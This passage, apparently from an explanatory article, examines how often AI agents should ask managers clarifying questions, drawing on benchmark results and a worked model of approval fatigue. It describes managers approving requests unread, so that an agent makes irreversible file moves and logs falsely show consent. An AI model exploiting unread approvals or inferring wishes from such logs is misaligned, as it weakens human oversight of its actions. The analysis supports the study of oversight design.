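Asking more often didn't lead to more success either. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its office sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, although GPT-5.2's questions tended to be more specific. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking questions lowered the completion rate.

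### What a question costs the person who answers

A manager who answers a question has to stop other work, find out what the agent is doing and then return to their own task. Pu and colleagues add that the agent's work may have to wait for the answer, and that too many questions reduce people's confidence in the agent. Some benchmarks now take these drawbacks into account. According to Gulati and colleagues, *HiL-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark by Mohamed Elfeki and colleagues, penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they need help.

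Agents can adjust to how much time a person has if someone tells them. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and had it make 300 attempts at the tool tasks with each description. In one, the user was sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. They measured progress as the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

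| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent's first 124 questions added almost 17 points, while going from 186 questions to 266 added only about 2. The agent also asked at roughly the right times. It asked about once per attempt when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the detail was easy to guess and the user was busy.

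This experiment doesn't account for answers getting worse as the agent asks more questions. A real manager who gets requests every few minutes may start to approve them without reading them. A "yes" would then mean only "keep going" to the agent.

This can quickly undo the benefit of asking. Suppose the agent has questions about several separate matters, each with the same stakes as permanently moving one live project's file. As before, the answer is worth 6.25 if the manager reads the question. If the manager says "yes" without reading it, the agent makes the move it would have been wrong to make on its own, with an expected loss of 8.75.

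Suppose the manager only has the patience to read ten of the agent's questions a day and approves the rest unread. The agent can't tell which questions the manager read, so it acts on every approval.

| Questions in a day | Read | Approved unread | Total value of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 31.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 18.75 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | −25 |

With fifteen questions, the answers are worth less than a third as much as with ten. With twenty, the agent would do better to ignore the answers and leave every doubtful file alone. People's attention doesn't really run out after a fixed number of questions, and they probably read alarming requests more carefully than dull ones. But the result still follows whenever extra questions make people less likely to read each one and a wrong move does much more harm than a right move does good.

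Approving requests without reading them also makes mistakes harder to trace. If the manager reflexively says "yes" and the agent moves a live project's file, the log will show that the agent asked and the manager agreed. A later reviewer could conclude that the manager wanted the file moved, and an agent that learns from such logs could conclude that the manager wants the next one moved too.

Asking one question about all the live projects uses up one of the manager's ten, while asking about each of the twenty files separately would use up all ten before the agent was halfway through. Saving questions for permanent steps, as Askell and Carlsmith recommend, also gives the manager a reason to read them, because each one concerns something that matters.

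### What simulated users can't show

None of these experiments could have detected whether a manager had stopped reading the agent's questions. The simulated user in *LHAW* reads every question and never gets tired. The "busy executive" is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, so nobody loses time when the agent ignores it. In *AM-Bench*, the user never replies.

The simulated user in *LHAW*, like those in training experiments such as CIGAsk, has a settled answer to give, so these benchmarks don't test what an agent does when a manager is still undecided. They also don't include several principals who want different things.

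A simulated user that answers only questions about details removed from the instruction can also give the agent a hint that real people don't. If the agent asks five questions and gets a useful answer to only one, it learns which detail was important. A real manager may talk at length about the folder names and forget to mention the live projects.

The researchers put a gap that matters in most of the tasks. In ordinary work, many instructions are complete enough, and an agent that asked in 97% of cases would mostly waste people's time. Pu and colleagues included 70 tasks with harmless gaps, which gives some idea of how often agents ask unnecessarily, but they didn't mix these with complete instructions in the proportions found in a real office.

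Finally, these studies don't cover the newest models. The oldest they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, and OpenAI has released models stronger than even the GPT-5.6 pair in *AM-Bench*. Newer agents may notice more gaps in their instructions, but better models don't make managers more patient. Only studies of real people at work could show how carefully they read the fortieth request of the day.
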